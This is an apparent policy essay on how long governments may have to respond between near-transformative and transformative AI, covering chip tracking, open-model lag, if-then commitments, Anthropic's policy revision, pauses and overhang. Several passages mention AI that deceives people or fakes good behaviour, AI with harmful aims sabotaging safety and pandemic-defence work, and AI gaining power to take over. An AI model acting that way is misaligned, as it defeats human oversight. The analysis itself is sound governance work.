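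While neither knows which will develop superintelligence first, the United States and China could agree that whichever does will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

An equal split of future power could become impossible well before the race ends. Suppose each side values a share at the square root of its size, so a quarter is worth half as much as the whole. Each would accept a guaranteed share only if it exceeded the square of its chance of winning. At even odds, both would accept anything over 25%. Once one side's chance passes 71%, it would demand more than half, and at 90% it would demand at least 81%. Such a deal also depends on the winner keeping its promise when nobody can force it to, and MacAskill and Moorhouse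 acknowledge that making the promise credible would be very hard.

AI researchers could refuse as a group to work for any company or government that crosses agreed limits. This gives them influence while companies depend on them, but they would lose most of it once AI could do their jobs.

### How long governments can rely on controlling a few companies

Many rules for advanced AI apply only to the largest developers. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will work only for a period, because developers with small budgets will nearly catch up. They start from a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

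*loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7*

C is the effective compute used in training, and loss cannot fall below 1.7 however large C becomes. Better chips and algorithms multiply every developer's effective compute by about 3.9 a year, and the largest developers also multiply their spending by about 3.6 a year. The largest developers get closer to 1.7 first, but then have little room left to improve, while the others are still improving.

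If two developers each start by spending $1,000 on training and only one increases its spending, the formula predicts that the gap between their models' losses peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. After ten years the gap has fallen to 0.09, although the larger developer then spends about $340 million and the smaller one still spends $1,000. With an older version of the formula, the gap peaks after about a decade.

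Gundlach and colleagues call the period when a few developers have a large advantage a "governance window". During this period, regulators can target those few developers, and trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. The same advantage also lets small groups accumulate power. After the window closes, limits on training computation would not stop powerful AI from spreading, so governments would have to regulate something else, such as data or algorithms.

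The weakest part of the argument is the step from loss to ability. Gundlach and colleagues accept that a tiny difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability, especially in contests where each side looks for situations the other handles badly. Hacking is such a contest. They are also unsure whether their model applies to AI that learns by trial and error or from its own data, since such AI no longer just imitates human text. They found that the best models users can run at a fixed low price have been catching up with the best models overall. But when they used model size as a rough proxy for training computation, the gap seemed constant or growing.

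The smaller developer's delay can also grow while the gap in loss shrinks. In the $1,000 example, the smaller developer has as much effective compute after ten years as the larger one had after 5.2, so it is almost five years behind. The delay matters more than the gap in loss to a government that wants to know how long it has before a dangerous ability spreads.

### How far open models trail closed ones

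Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and controls access. Epoch AI estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each day from January to May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate for hacking.

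| Ability | Open models or period | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | Models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

Open models probably trail closed ones by more than four months in general ability. The four-month estimate rises to six if an open model has to score higher than the closed one, rather than just not significantly worse. Open models also trailed by 8 points on Epoch's index, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. Closed developers also do not always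 release their best systems.

The general delay grew slightly, and the two estimates for hacking in 2026 come from different tests, so these figures do not show a steady convergence. But they do not refute Gundlach and colleagues either, because open developers do not have fixed small budgets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's effective compute should be a year behind. The measured delay is shorter, perhaps because open developers learn from closed models or because benchmarks overstate open models' abilities.

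The delay before an open model catches up limits how long a government can respond through a closed model's developer. The developer can monitor users, ban some of them, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI notes that releasing an open model permanently removes these options. If an open model matches a dangerous ability after six months, and it takes three months to recognize that ability, governments have three months left to respond. That is enough time for an emergency letter and possibly an executive order, but not for either of the state laws compared earlier.

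For some hacking abilities, that date has already passed. In October 2026, Epoch found that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) likewise judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, another open model, capable of much of the coding and agent work that had made Anthropic's revenue grow.

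Rules for a few companies would keep some value as long as the delay lasted, because each new closed model would have abilities that no open model had yet. Governments could also try to stop developers from publishing dangerous weights. American law alone would not be enough, since Chinese companies develop many of the leading open models. The White House's voluntary reviews also reportedly do not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A ban would also make defence harder. Hugging Face, for example, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

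### Which closing dates have evidence behind them

The case that governments cannot recall a released model is strong because people can easily copy software. Researchers have measured how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, though their estimates differ by several months. The date when a training ban becomes unenforceable is much less certain. Estimating it requires projecting how fast better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for training, but researchers cannot measure that rate precisely, and nobody knows how much computing power is needed to begin with.

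Barnett acknowledges that the points of no return are unclear. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can reliably say what a model will be able to do before it is trained. His evidence supports the claim that several options are getting harder to use, but it doesn't show when they would close. He concludes that governments should act early to keep their options open. Whether that is right depends partly on the downsides of acting early.

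Governments could probably still track new AI chips at the end of a two-year interval. The main reason is that a few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, using machines and memory from a few suppliers, and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Most existing computing capacity is also in a small number of large data centres, though smuggling and legitimate sales are spreading chips more widely.

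Tracking new chips does little about old ones that are already missing. Suppose 1% of the world's AI computing capacity is untracked today and that amount never grows. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, in two years those chips could train any model that all of today's chips combined could train now, provided someone could connect them. With threefold annual improvement, it would take a little over four years. Concentrated chip production also does nothing to contain a model that runs on a few chips.

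Keeping the chip supply chain concentrated could make it easier for a small group to use AI to dominate the rest. To prevent that, MacAskill and Moorhouse want democratic countries to share data centres and the most important parts of the supply chain. Barnett wants the supply chain to stay narrow so that governments can monitor it. A few factories spread across several democracies might meet both aims, but each additional country that can make advanced chips would have to join any later agreement.

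### Options that open late

Some responses become possible only shortly before transformative AI arrives. Barnett thinks leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections of AI today but might if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. The technology for inspecting AI isn't ready either, because engineers have only prototypes of systems that could detect whether a chip is training a model or running one, and the finished systems would have to withstand attacks by governments.

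MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could help governments reach an agreement by exchanging secrets that neither would reveal to the other, then deleting everything except the agreement. Other AI tools could check compliance without exposing unrelated information.

A ban of this kind can work only once monitoring is ready, and only until a small number of unmonitored chips can train a dangerous model. In the earlier illustration, new chips with built-in monitoring needed four years to reach about 90% of the world's computing capacity. In this section's example, if algorithms improved tenfold a year, 100 unmonitored chips could train a dangerous model after three years, so the ban would start to fail a year before monitoring was ready. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the ban could work for a little over two years. Responses that rely on AI tools may have a similar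 problem, because a system able to broker a treaty between rival powers might also be able to do AI research, which would make the treaty's limits much harder to enforce.

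## Preparing in advance or waiting to respond

A government that acts before near-transformative AI appears must rely on forecasts alone, so it may restrict the wrong thing. Winter and Bullock point out that early action can also lock in badly designed rules, so the government cannot count on fixing its mistakes later. Waiting would let it test real systems, but it may then have too little time left to respond before transformative AI arrives.

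### What preparation is worth

Davidson's 2023 odds can illustrate how much preparation helps. Davidson gave a 50% chance that the step from 20%-AI to 100%-AI would take less than three years, so a measure that needs three years would be ready in time in about half of cases. If officials drafted the law, hired the staff and designed the tests beforehand, they might cut the time needed to one year, and the measure would be ready in about three quarters of cases.

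The example uses Davidson's markers as the start and end of the interval and ignores recognition delays and closing dates. Its odds are also old, and later evidence points to shorter intervals. Under Davidson's odds for a world where 100%-AI is much easier to train, the measure would be in time in 30% of cases without preparation and 60% with it.

Preparing in advance helps only if the interval between near-transformative and transformative AI lasts one to three years. If the interval is longer, an unprepared government would still have time to respond. If it is shorter, even a prepared government would be too late, and only a measure already in force could help. Passing the measure now would cover intervals of any length, but it might turn out to be the wrong measure.

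A small calculation shows when that risk is worth taking. Let B be the benefit of the right measure if it takes effect in time, and C the harm done by the wrong one. Officials think there is a 50% chance that they have the right measure, and they will find out once near-transformative AI exists. If preparation costs almost nothing, the expected results are

*act now: 0.5B − 0.5C*

*prepare, then decide: 0.75 × 0.5B = 0.375B*

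Acting now is better if C is less than a quarter of B, or less than 40% of B with the shorter intervals. If officials were 80% sure they had the right measure, acting now would be better under Davidson's main odds as long as the wrong measure did less harm than the right one did good. People who disagree about when to act may therefore disagree about the length of the interval, how well anyone can design a rule today, or how much harm a bad rule would do.

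### Building capacity while restricting little

Winter and Bullock call their own answer "radical optionality". A government would avoid heavy regulation for now and build up what it needs to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions: that transformative AI could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that the capacity to provide it takes years to build. They recommend:

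- reports from leading companies to the government about test results and security, with a public version that leaves out trade secrets, and later audits
- legal protection for employees who report serious dangers, even if their company has broken no law
- a law that establishes and funds CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, with a wider role
- legal definitions that an agency can update without a new statute
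- government standards for protecting model weights from theft
- better pay and faster hiring for technical staff, and a reserve of outside experts for emergencies

These measures would cost companies little. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Winter and Bullock think even a 5% chance of improving the outcome of a change as large as the industrial revolution would justify almost unlimited government spending. They consider even the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, roughly ten times CAISI's, far too small.

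Even people who dislike regulation have a reason to support preparing in advance. A government that suddenly discovers how powerful AI has become may panic and regulate harshly or incompetently, while one that already has good information and experienced staff can regulate more lightly.

One objection is that regulators with new tools will look for excuses to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that most of their proposed measures collect information instead of giving anyone power to restrict AI. They leave out wider emergency powers because a government could abuse them. They cite a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to them to be using powers intended for foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

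A government that followed radical optionality could have excellent information and staff when near-transformative AI arrived but still lack the legal power to stop a training run. California and New York each took about nine months to get their AI laws from bill to signature. If transformative AI followed a year later, and officials recognised near-transformative AI immediately, passing a new law at that pace would leave about three months to enforce it. Radical optionality therefore shortens the time needed to build capacity much more than the time needed to obtain legal authority.

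### How early rules go wrong

Winter and Bullock are reluctant to restrict AI now because lawmakers have often aimed at the wrong technology. In 1992, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to regulate home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. The AI bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another one to change the threshold.

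A bad federal rule could also take years to correct, since Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. The EU did postpone parts of its AI Act within eight months, but companies wanted that change. There may be no comparable group pressing lawmakers to strengthen a rule that is too weak.

Early rules can also entrench the largest companies. Compliance that costs $5 million a year takes 0.05% of a $10 billion budget but 10% of a $50 million one. Legislators usually exempt smaller developers to avoid this. Winter and Bullock think California's $100 million threshold was probably meant to reassure startups, but it went out of date faster than any other part of the bill.

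Rules can keep people from benefiting from a technology. Winter and Bullock estimate that barriers to nuclear power have probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. Delays to AI could do more harm if AI would otherwise have cured diseases or prevented a pandemic. But Winter and Bullock also argue against having no rules at all, since hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons.

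Winter and Bullock chose these examples to make a point and do not count how often early rules have succeeded. The examples are evidence mainly against detailed rules that name a device or a sum of money. They give little reason to oppose a duty to report test results, which would still be useful if AI developed in an unexpected direction.

### Fixing the response in advance

Besides acting now or waiting, a government or company can decide now what it will do later. Karnofsky describes such "if-then commitments" in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). They require specific safeguards once a model has a specific capability, and require developers to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready.

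His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "tripwire" is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may offer such a model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice, and must store the weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing before the model reaches the tripwire.

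In principle, researchers could test for the tripwire by giving untrained people a laboratory and the model, asking them to make the weapon, and comparing them with a group that had no model. Nobody can safely run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes substitutes:

- Participants could attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless pathogen.
- A human expert could play the part of the model over a chat channel, which would show where novices most need help.
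- Researchers could ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. This is much cheaper, and a model that does badly is unlikely to be able to replace an expert.

People can accept such a commitment without agreeing on when the danger will arrive, because it requires little beyond testing until the capability appears, and safeguards only once it does. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that could serve as triggers. Governments could gain even more than companies from if-then rules, because legislators can debate and pass a law with a trigger before the interval begins.

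If safeguards take time to build, the trigger has to come well before the danger. If they take a year and time horizons double every four months, models will be able to complete tasks eight times as long by the time the safeguards are ready. A danger that starts at 160-hour tasks would therefore need a trigger at 20 hours, but METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer between the trigger and the danger, but a sudden jump in ability could carry a model across the whole buffer at once.

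### Anthropic's revision of its commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was one of the best-known sets of if-then commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic gave up that unilateral commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave Time the same reason, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining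 safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and to grade itself against public goals that it says are not hard commitments.

Karnofsky had joined Anthropic by then and pushed for the change for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he describes a problem that would remain even without competitors. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer argue convincingly that its models posed little risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects companies to stay in it for a long time.

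The grey zone exists partly because of how the tests work. A model that fails an easy biology test is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky once imagined a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to avoid serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act. He now considers that a mistake, and thinks a company that paused alone in the grey zone would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm.

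He also found that the higher levels of the old policy created bad incentives. They implied that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers, possibly within two years. He saw no plausible way to do that without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting its models so much that the effect would be similar. Still, he credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons, work that required cooperation between many departments.

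Critics objected that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the commitments the company abandoned include one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic's employees never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did. Karnofsky replies that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors did not follow, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression of a stronger commitment.

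Another forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, imagines a list of reasons to pause that someone might have written in 2020, including AI that appears to deceive people or fake good behaviour. Models have since done or nearly done everything on the list, so the post concludes that companies should pause now. People may have good reasons to find these signs less alarming than they would have in 2020. But a company can use the same reasoning to explain away any trigger for a pause after reaching it, much as researchers explained away Deep Blue's victory at chess.

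Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a company has kept a commitment when the company judges its own safeguards. As Karnofsky described OpenAI's framework in 2024, the company could continue to develop a model only if it rated the risk "high" or lower after counting safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite rating it Critical for hacking. That would not necessarily have broken the original rule, because safeguards could have lowered the rating.

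This record counts against voluntary triggers more than against legal ones. A law would also bind a company's domestic competitors, but not foreign developers, so it would remove part of Anthropic's reason for backing out. Company policies have also helped governments write such laws, which was one of Karnofsky's original aims. GovAI notes that these policies served as a foundation for the AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

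Lawmakers would still have to choose the trigger carefully. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. By September, Anthropic had found no acceleration of that size from AI, although Claude was leading 26% of its research. If that level of automation marks the start of the interval between near-transformative and transformative AI, a government that copied Anthropic's threshold would lose part of the interval before it began to respond.

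### Using AI to protect against AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose work Davidson built on, has considered what people could do with very little time. In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (2026), an interview recorded in October 2025, she estimates that AI could go from automating AI research to being uncontrollably powerful in perhaps a year or less. She calls this period "crunch time". It would end with superintelligence and begin later than the interval, which starts when AI can do a substantial share of AI research.

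Her plan is to move as much AI labour as possible from improving AI to protecting people from it. AI systems could work on making their successors safe, repair software flaws before attackers find them, develop defences against new pathogens and help governments find compromises. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of this in their published safety plans.

Cotra points out that people have often used a technology to solve the problems it creates, although doing this with AI sounds circular. For example, cars helped criminals escape, and the police got cars too. AI that is good at AI research could also help train systems for work that existing models do badly, such as biodefence.

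The plan depends on several conditions that Cotra sets out in the full 80,000 Hours transcript. Crunch time has to last at least six months to a year, and people have to notice it. AI has to be useful for more than AI research before it becomes too dangerous to use. People also need good reasons to trust its work, because checking everything slows the work down and checking too little may give AI the power to take over.

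Cotra would start beforehand on whatever will still take a long time when AI labour is plentiful:

- **Physical supplies.** Governments and charities could stockpile protective equipment and vaccines, because AI may become good at designing a defence before it can manufacture one.
- **Familiar ideas.** Leaders are more likely to consider a US–China treaty to slow AI and put more computing into safety if people have discussed the idea for years.
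- **AI in government.** Red tape makes it harder for agencies than for companies to adopt AI, so regulators could end up with horses and buggies while companies have fast cars.
- **Public warning signs.** Companies could publish their best internal test scores every three months, along with the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews. Cotra thinks that a small agency that received this information in confidence would struggle to interpret it quickly or to convince everyone else.
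- **Access to computing.** A charity could buy chips and rent them out until crunch time, or invest in companies whose shares would rise if computing became scarce.

Cotra thinks the plan would most likely fail because companies would not carry it out. They have not said how much AI labour they would redirect, and they would face enormous pressure from competitors to keep improving their models. A company with AI equivalent to 100,000 excellent researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety. A law requiring half of this labour to go to safety would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would need deep technical knowledge to decide what counted as safety research. She suggests that companies increase the share steadily as AI improves, so they don't have to reorganise suddenly in a crisis.

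The plan could fail in other ways. AI with harmful aims would have reason to sabotage work on pandemic defences as well as AI safety. The most capable systems might be good at AI research and little else. People would then know that crunch time had begun but have no useful help from AI. A developer might keep its best model to itself. Some steps would also still depend on people. Even if AI had drafted a treaty, American and Chinese officials would have to meet and agree on it.

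Cotra's plan makes the best of a short period, but she would much prefer to spread the transition over 10 or 20 years. The plan relies heavily on AI companies because they control the models and the computing power. Governments could take an active part if they had already decided how to make companies redirect AI labour, or had bought enough computing power to do some of the defensive work themselves.

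### Prohibiting superintelligence before another warning

Some people think governments have already had enough warning. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, urges them to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot (Miotti 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, also favours an international halt to developing more dangerous AI.

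The best argument for their position is that a limit on training gets harder to enforce as algorithms improve, whether or not anyone has recognised near-transformative AI. This holds even if the interval is long. Monitoring also takes time to build. If it took four years, as in the earlier illustration, and governments started at the beginning of a two-year interval, they would finish two years after transformative AI arrived.

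Waiting for the first near-transformative system could also mean acting too late, because that system might already be dangerous enough for Barnett's ban to cover. In 2026, the federal government responded to the Hugging Face attack with a voluntary accord, so there is little reason to expect a better response next time.

Supporters of a ban think that B in the earlier calculation is enormous because it includes human survival. Winter and Bullock are not convinced that the possible losses outweigh the possible gains, because powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Their argument is weaker against a temporary ban, because extinction is permanent but most of AI's benefits would only be delayed. Still, a delay would also harm people, including anyone who dies of a disease that AI would have cured in the meantime.

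The main practical objection is that governments will not agree. Winter and Bullock think that a treaty banning frontier AI development has no realistic chance in the near future, and that if democracies alone stopped, authoritarian states would almost certainly continue. The US government's June order ruled out even mandatory licensing.

A campaign for a ban could still be useful preparation. If Cotra is right that leaders need years to get used to an idea, someone has to propose it before they are ready to accept it. But the campaign could also backfire, because people who hear demands for drastic action while the evidence is unclear may ignore the next warning. Karnofsky's worry about crying wolf applies to campaigners as well as companies. Neither effect has been measured, so the campaign's value as preparation is a matter of judgement.

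Even a government willing to regulate superintelligence would have to define it in a rule. Barnett's regime limits training computation, but that limit would go out of date as algorithms improved, as would California's $100 million threshold. An agency would need the power to lower the limit without waiting for a new law or treaty. Winter and Bullock recommend this kind of flexible authority.

### Whether to concentrate on the scenarios with least time

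Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions the idea that if transformative AI could arrive very soon, all effort should go into that case. This idea resembles advice that Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave safety researchers in 2014. The paper compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045.

The note distinguishes between lowering the risk that AI takes over and improving the future if it does not. The value of lowering the risk depends on how good the future would be without a takeover, while the value of improving that future depends on how likely people are to avoid a takeover. Lowering the risk by a given amount is worth more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, because Forethought expects the future without a takeover to be better in the 2035 scenario.

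Extra years also let people build up resources. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by roughly 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. But governments and other funders would probably have taken up many of the best opportunities by then.

Forethought concludes that work against AI takeover probably does the most good if full automation is 2 to 10 years away, with direct work best suited to the shorter end of that range and funding to the longer end. Work on improving the future in other ways probably does the most good if full automation is more than 10 years away. Forethought presents these conclusions as rough, and they depend on guesses about large questions, such as how much influence China will have.

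The argument is about the time until AI research is automated rather than the length of the interval, but Forethought expects a slower takeoff if automation comes later. The argument is also about where one more researcher or dollar would help most, whereas a government has to protect its citizens in every scenario and so has less freedom to focus on one. For officials, the lesson is that a measure can be worthwhile even if it wouldn't help in the fastest scenario. Training technical staff over five years would do little if AI research were fully automated in 2027, but it could matter a great deal if that happened in 2035.

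### Which intervals favour which approach

Beliefs about the interval explain much of the disagreement, though not all of it.

| If the interval is likely to be | The approach it favours | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks or a few months | Prohibition now | Governments can agree on a ban and enforce it before the interval begins |
| About six months to two years | Cotra's plan to redirect AI labour | AI is useful for defence before it is uncontrollable, and companies redirect it |
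| One to three years | Radical optionality | Governments can obtain the legal powers they still lack |
| Longer than the safeguards take to build, with gradual progress | If-then commitments | Tests can detect the trigger, and competitors face the same rule |
| A decade or more | Waiting, then regulating | Options stay open, and officials notice what is happening |

Someone who expects a long interval can also favour prohibition, if they think a ban will be possible only early on. Cotra has noticed that even people who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down might want fairly similar speeds if they agreed on what would happen by default. In her account, the first group often expects AI's benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread and would like to cut that to 35, while the second expects the transition to take perhaps a year and would like it to last ten.

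Most of these approaches can work together. Cotra's plan and if-then commitments both need the information and expertise that Winter and Bullock want governments to build, and supporters of stricter rules should, they argue, back Winter and Bullock's measures too. The main disagreement is over whether to restrict AI development now.

An interval of about two years is in the range where preparation helps most, but there is a substantial chance that it will last less than one year, so some measures have to be in force before it begins. The best candidates are measures that would do little harm if they turned out to be mistaken. Reporting duties and whistleblower protections easily meet that test, as do laws that restrict nothing until a specified event triggers them, provided they are not triggered by mistake. A ban meets it only for someone who thinks the danger is very large or the benefits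 of AI can wait.

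## Whether the interval can be lengthened

Preparation helps governments use whatever interval they get. Slowing AI development after the first near-transformative system exists could lengthen the interval, giving them more time to respond to something they can examine. If the slowdown instead delays that first system, governments get more years of working from forecasts, and the interval afterwards may be no longer than it would have been.

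Suppose near-transformative AI would arrive in month 12 and transformative AI in month 36, but developers pause for 12 months at some point and later make up half the lost time.

| When developers pause | Near-transformative AI arrives | Transformative AI arrives | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Month 12 | Month 36 | 24 months |
| Before near-transformative AI, making up time before it arrives | Month 18 | Month 42 | 24 months |
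| Before near-transformative AI, making up time after it arrives | Month 24 | Month 42 | 18 months |
| During the interval | Month 12 | Month 42 | 30 months |

Each pause delays transformative AI by six months, but only the last one lengthens the interval, and one of the others shortens it. A later start also shortened the interval in Davidson's 2023 simulation.

If the 26% of Anthropic's research that Claude does counts as a substantial share, the interval has already begun, and any slowdown from now on would lengthen it.

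### How much of a pause developers recover

A pause rarely stops everything that AI progress depends on. While developers hold back from large training runs, factories can keep making chips and researchers can keep finding better algorithms. When the pause ends, developers can use all of this at once, so progress is faster than it would otherwise have been. Researchers call the unused stock an "overhang". What a pause gains is therefore

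*net gain = pause length × (1 − share later recovered)*

A 12-month pause gains six months if developers later recover half of it.

How much time governments gain from a pause depends on what it covers. Davidson estimated that about half of the growth in effective compute had come from higher spending, and the rest from cheaper chips and better algorithms. If a one-year ban on large training runs let companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms, they could resume with the model they would have trained anyway, and governments would gain almost no time. If the ban also froze companies' spending, and spending did not jump afterwards, governments would gain about six months. Gaining close to the full 12 months would require stopping research too.

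In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project uses the group's model to estimate the effects of some real proposals. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay to one model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued. Developers would make up about 94% of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

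A "waiting period" rule does better. It requires a company that has trained a more capable model to wait before using it for AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The longer waiting period would also add roughly 1.5 to 3 months between the two milestones, when governments would be dealing with very capable systems. It probably works better than delaying a training run because it slows the research feedback loop each time a new model appears, while a training run is delayed only once and other research continues in the meantime. These figures are medians with wide ranges. The estimates for the longer period also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement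 to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

### The argument for building early

The overhang can also be a reason to build AI sooner. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that the safest combination was an early start and a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post by two people outside OpenAI, reconstructs the case:

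1. A slow takeoff gives safety research and regulation time to keep up with AI.
2. Takeoff is more likely to be slow if it starts soon. While computing power is scarce, developers cannot suddenly train something far larger. There are also only a few leading companies, most of them worried about the risks, so they could still agree to slow down.
3. Time during takeoff is more useful than time before it, so people should be willing to give up some early months to gain later ones.

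According to the post, a late start followed by a slow takeoff would be even better but is less likely. On this view, a pause could be dangerous because chips would pile up until somebody used them.

The second step depends on when companies reach the limit of what they can spend. Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, distinguishes a "ramp-up" phase, in which developers keep raising their budgets, from a later phase in which training can grow only as chips get cheaper. If transformative AI comes after the ramp-up, building early could use up the overhang and slow the takeoff. If it comes during the ramp-up, companies can still spend much more, and building early mostly makes it arrive sooner.

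If budgets stopped rising, effective compute would grow by half an order of magnitude a year on Davidson's figures for the decade before 2023, so his 10,000-fold gap would take eight years to cross instead of four. But the ramp-up in spending does not seem to have ended. OpenAI's models improved much faster in 2026, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing. Successful early products also help companies raise money for more chips. A forum post from February 2024 made this objection in its title, *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*.

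The research feedback loop is another problem, because takeoff could be fast even with no spare hardware if AI can improve software quickly enough on a fixed stock of chips. Building early also gives researchers AI tools sooner. A commenter under the forum post pointed out that coding tools such as Codex had already sped up AI research, so superintelligence would arrive later if companies deployed no such tools until they could build superintelligence itself.

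Another commenter objected that companies cannot simply choose a slow takeoff, because the technology largely determines its speed. A third defended acceleration by guessing that it would lower humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0% if takeoff is fast and safety is hard, but raise it from 5% to 50% if the overhang matters and safety is merely tricky. With those numbers, acceleration is the better choice even if the second scenario has only a 3% chance of being true. That conclusion depends almost entirely on the 50% guess, which is unsupported.

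### Why a month gained late may be worth more

Many people who reject early building still accept its third step. Safety researchers can run experiments on powerful systems only once those systems exist, and legislators tend to respond to products already in use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the safety of the models of that time to learning human psychology from bacteria, because those models could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Current models can do both, so researchers can learn much more from them.

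AI can also help with safety research now. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes one observer who thinks that a year's pause at GPT-2 would have changed nothing, but who has been "shocked" by how much AI agents speed up the best safety researchers. A commenter under the post on early building guessed that time during takeoff is worth ten times as much for safety research as time before it. Nobody has measured this ratio, but if the guess is right, safety research would gain from giving up nine early months for one late month.

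However, a late pause may be the hardest to agree on. Companies have more money at stake by then, and each knows that its rivals are close behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better individually by refusing. If a late pause were worth five times as much as an early one but companies were only one-fifth as likely to agree to it, the two would have the same expected value.

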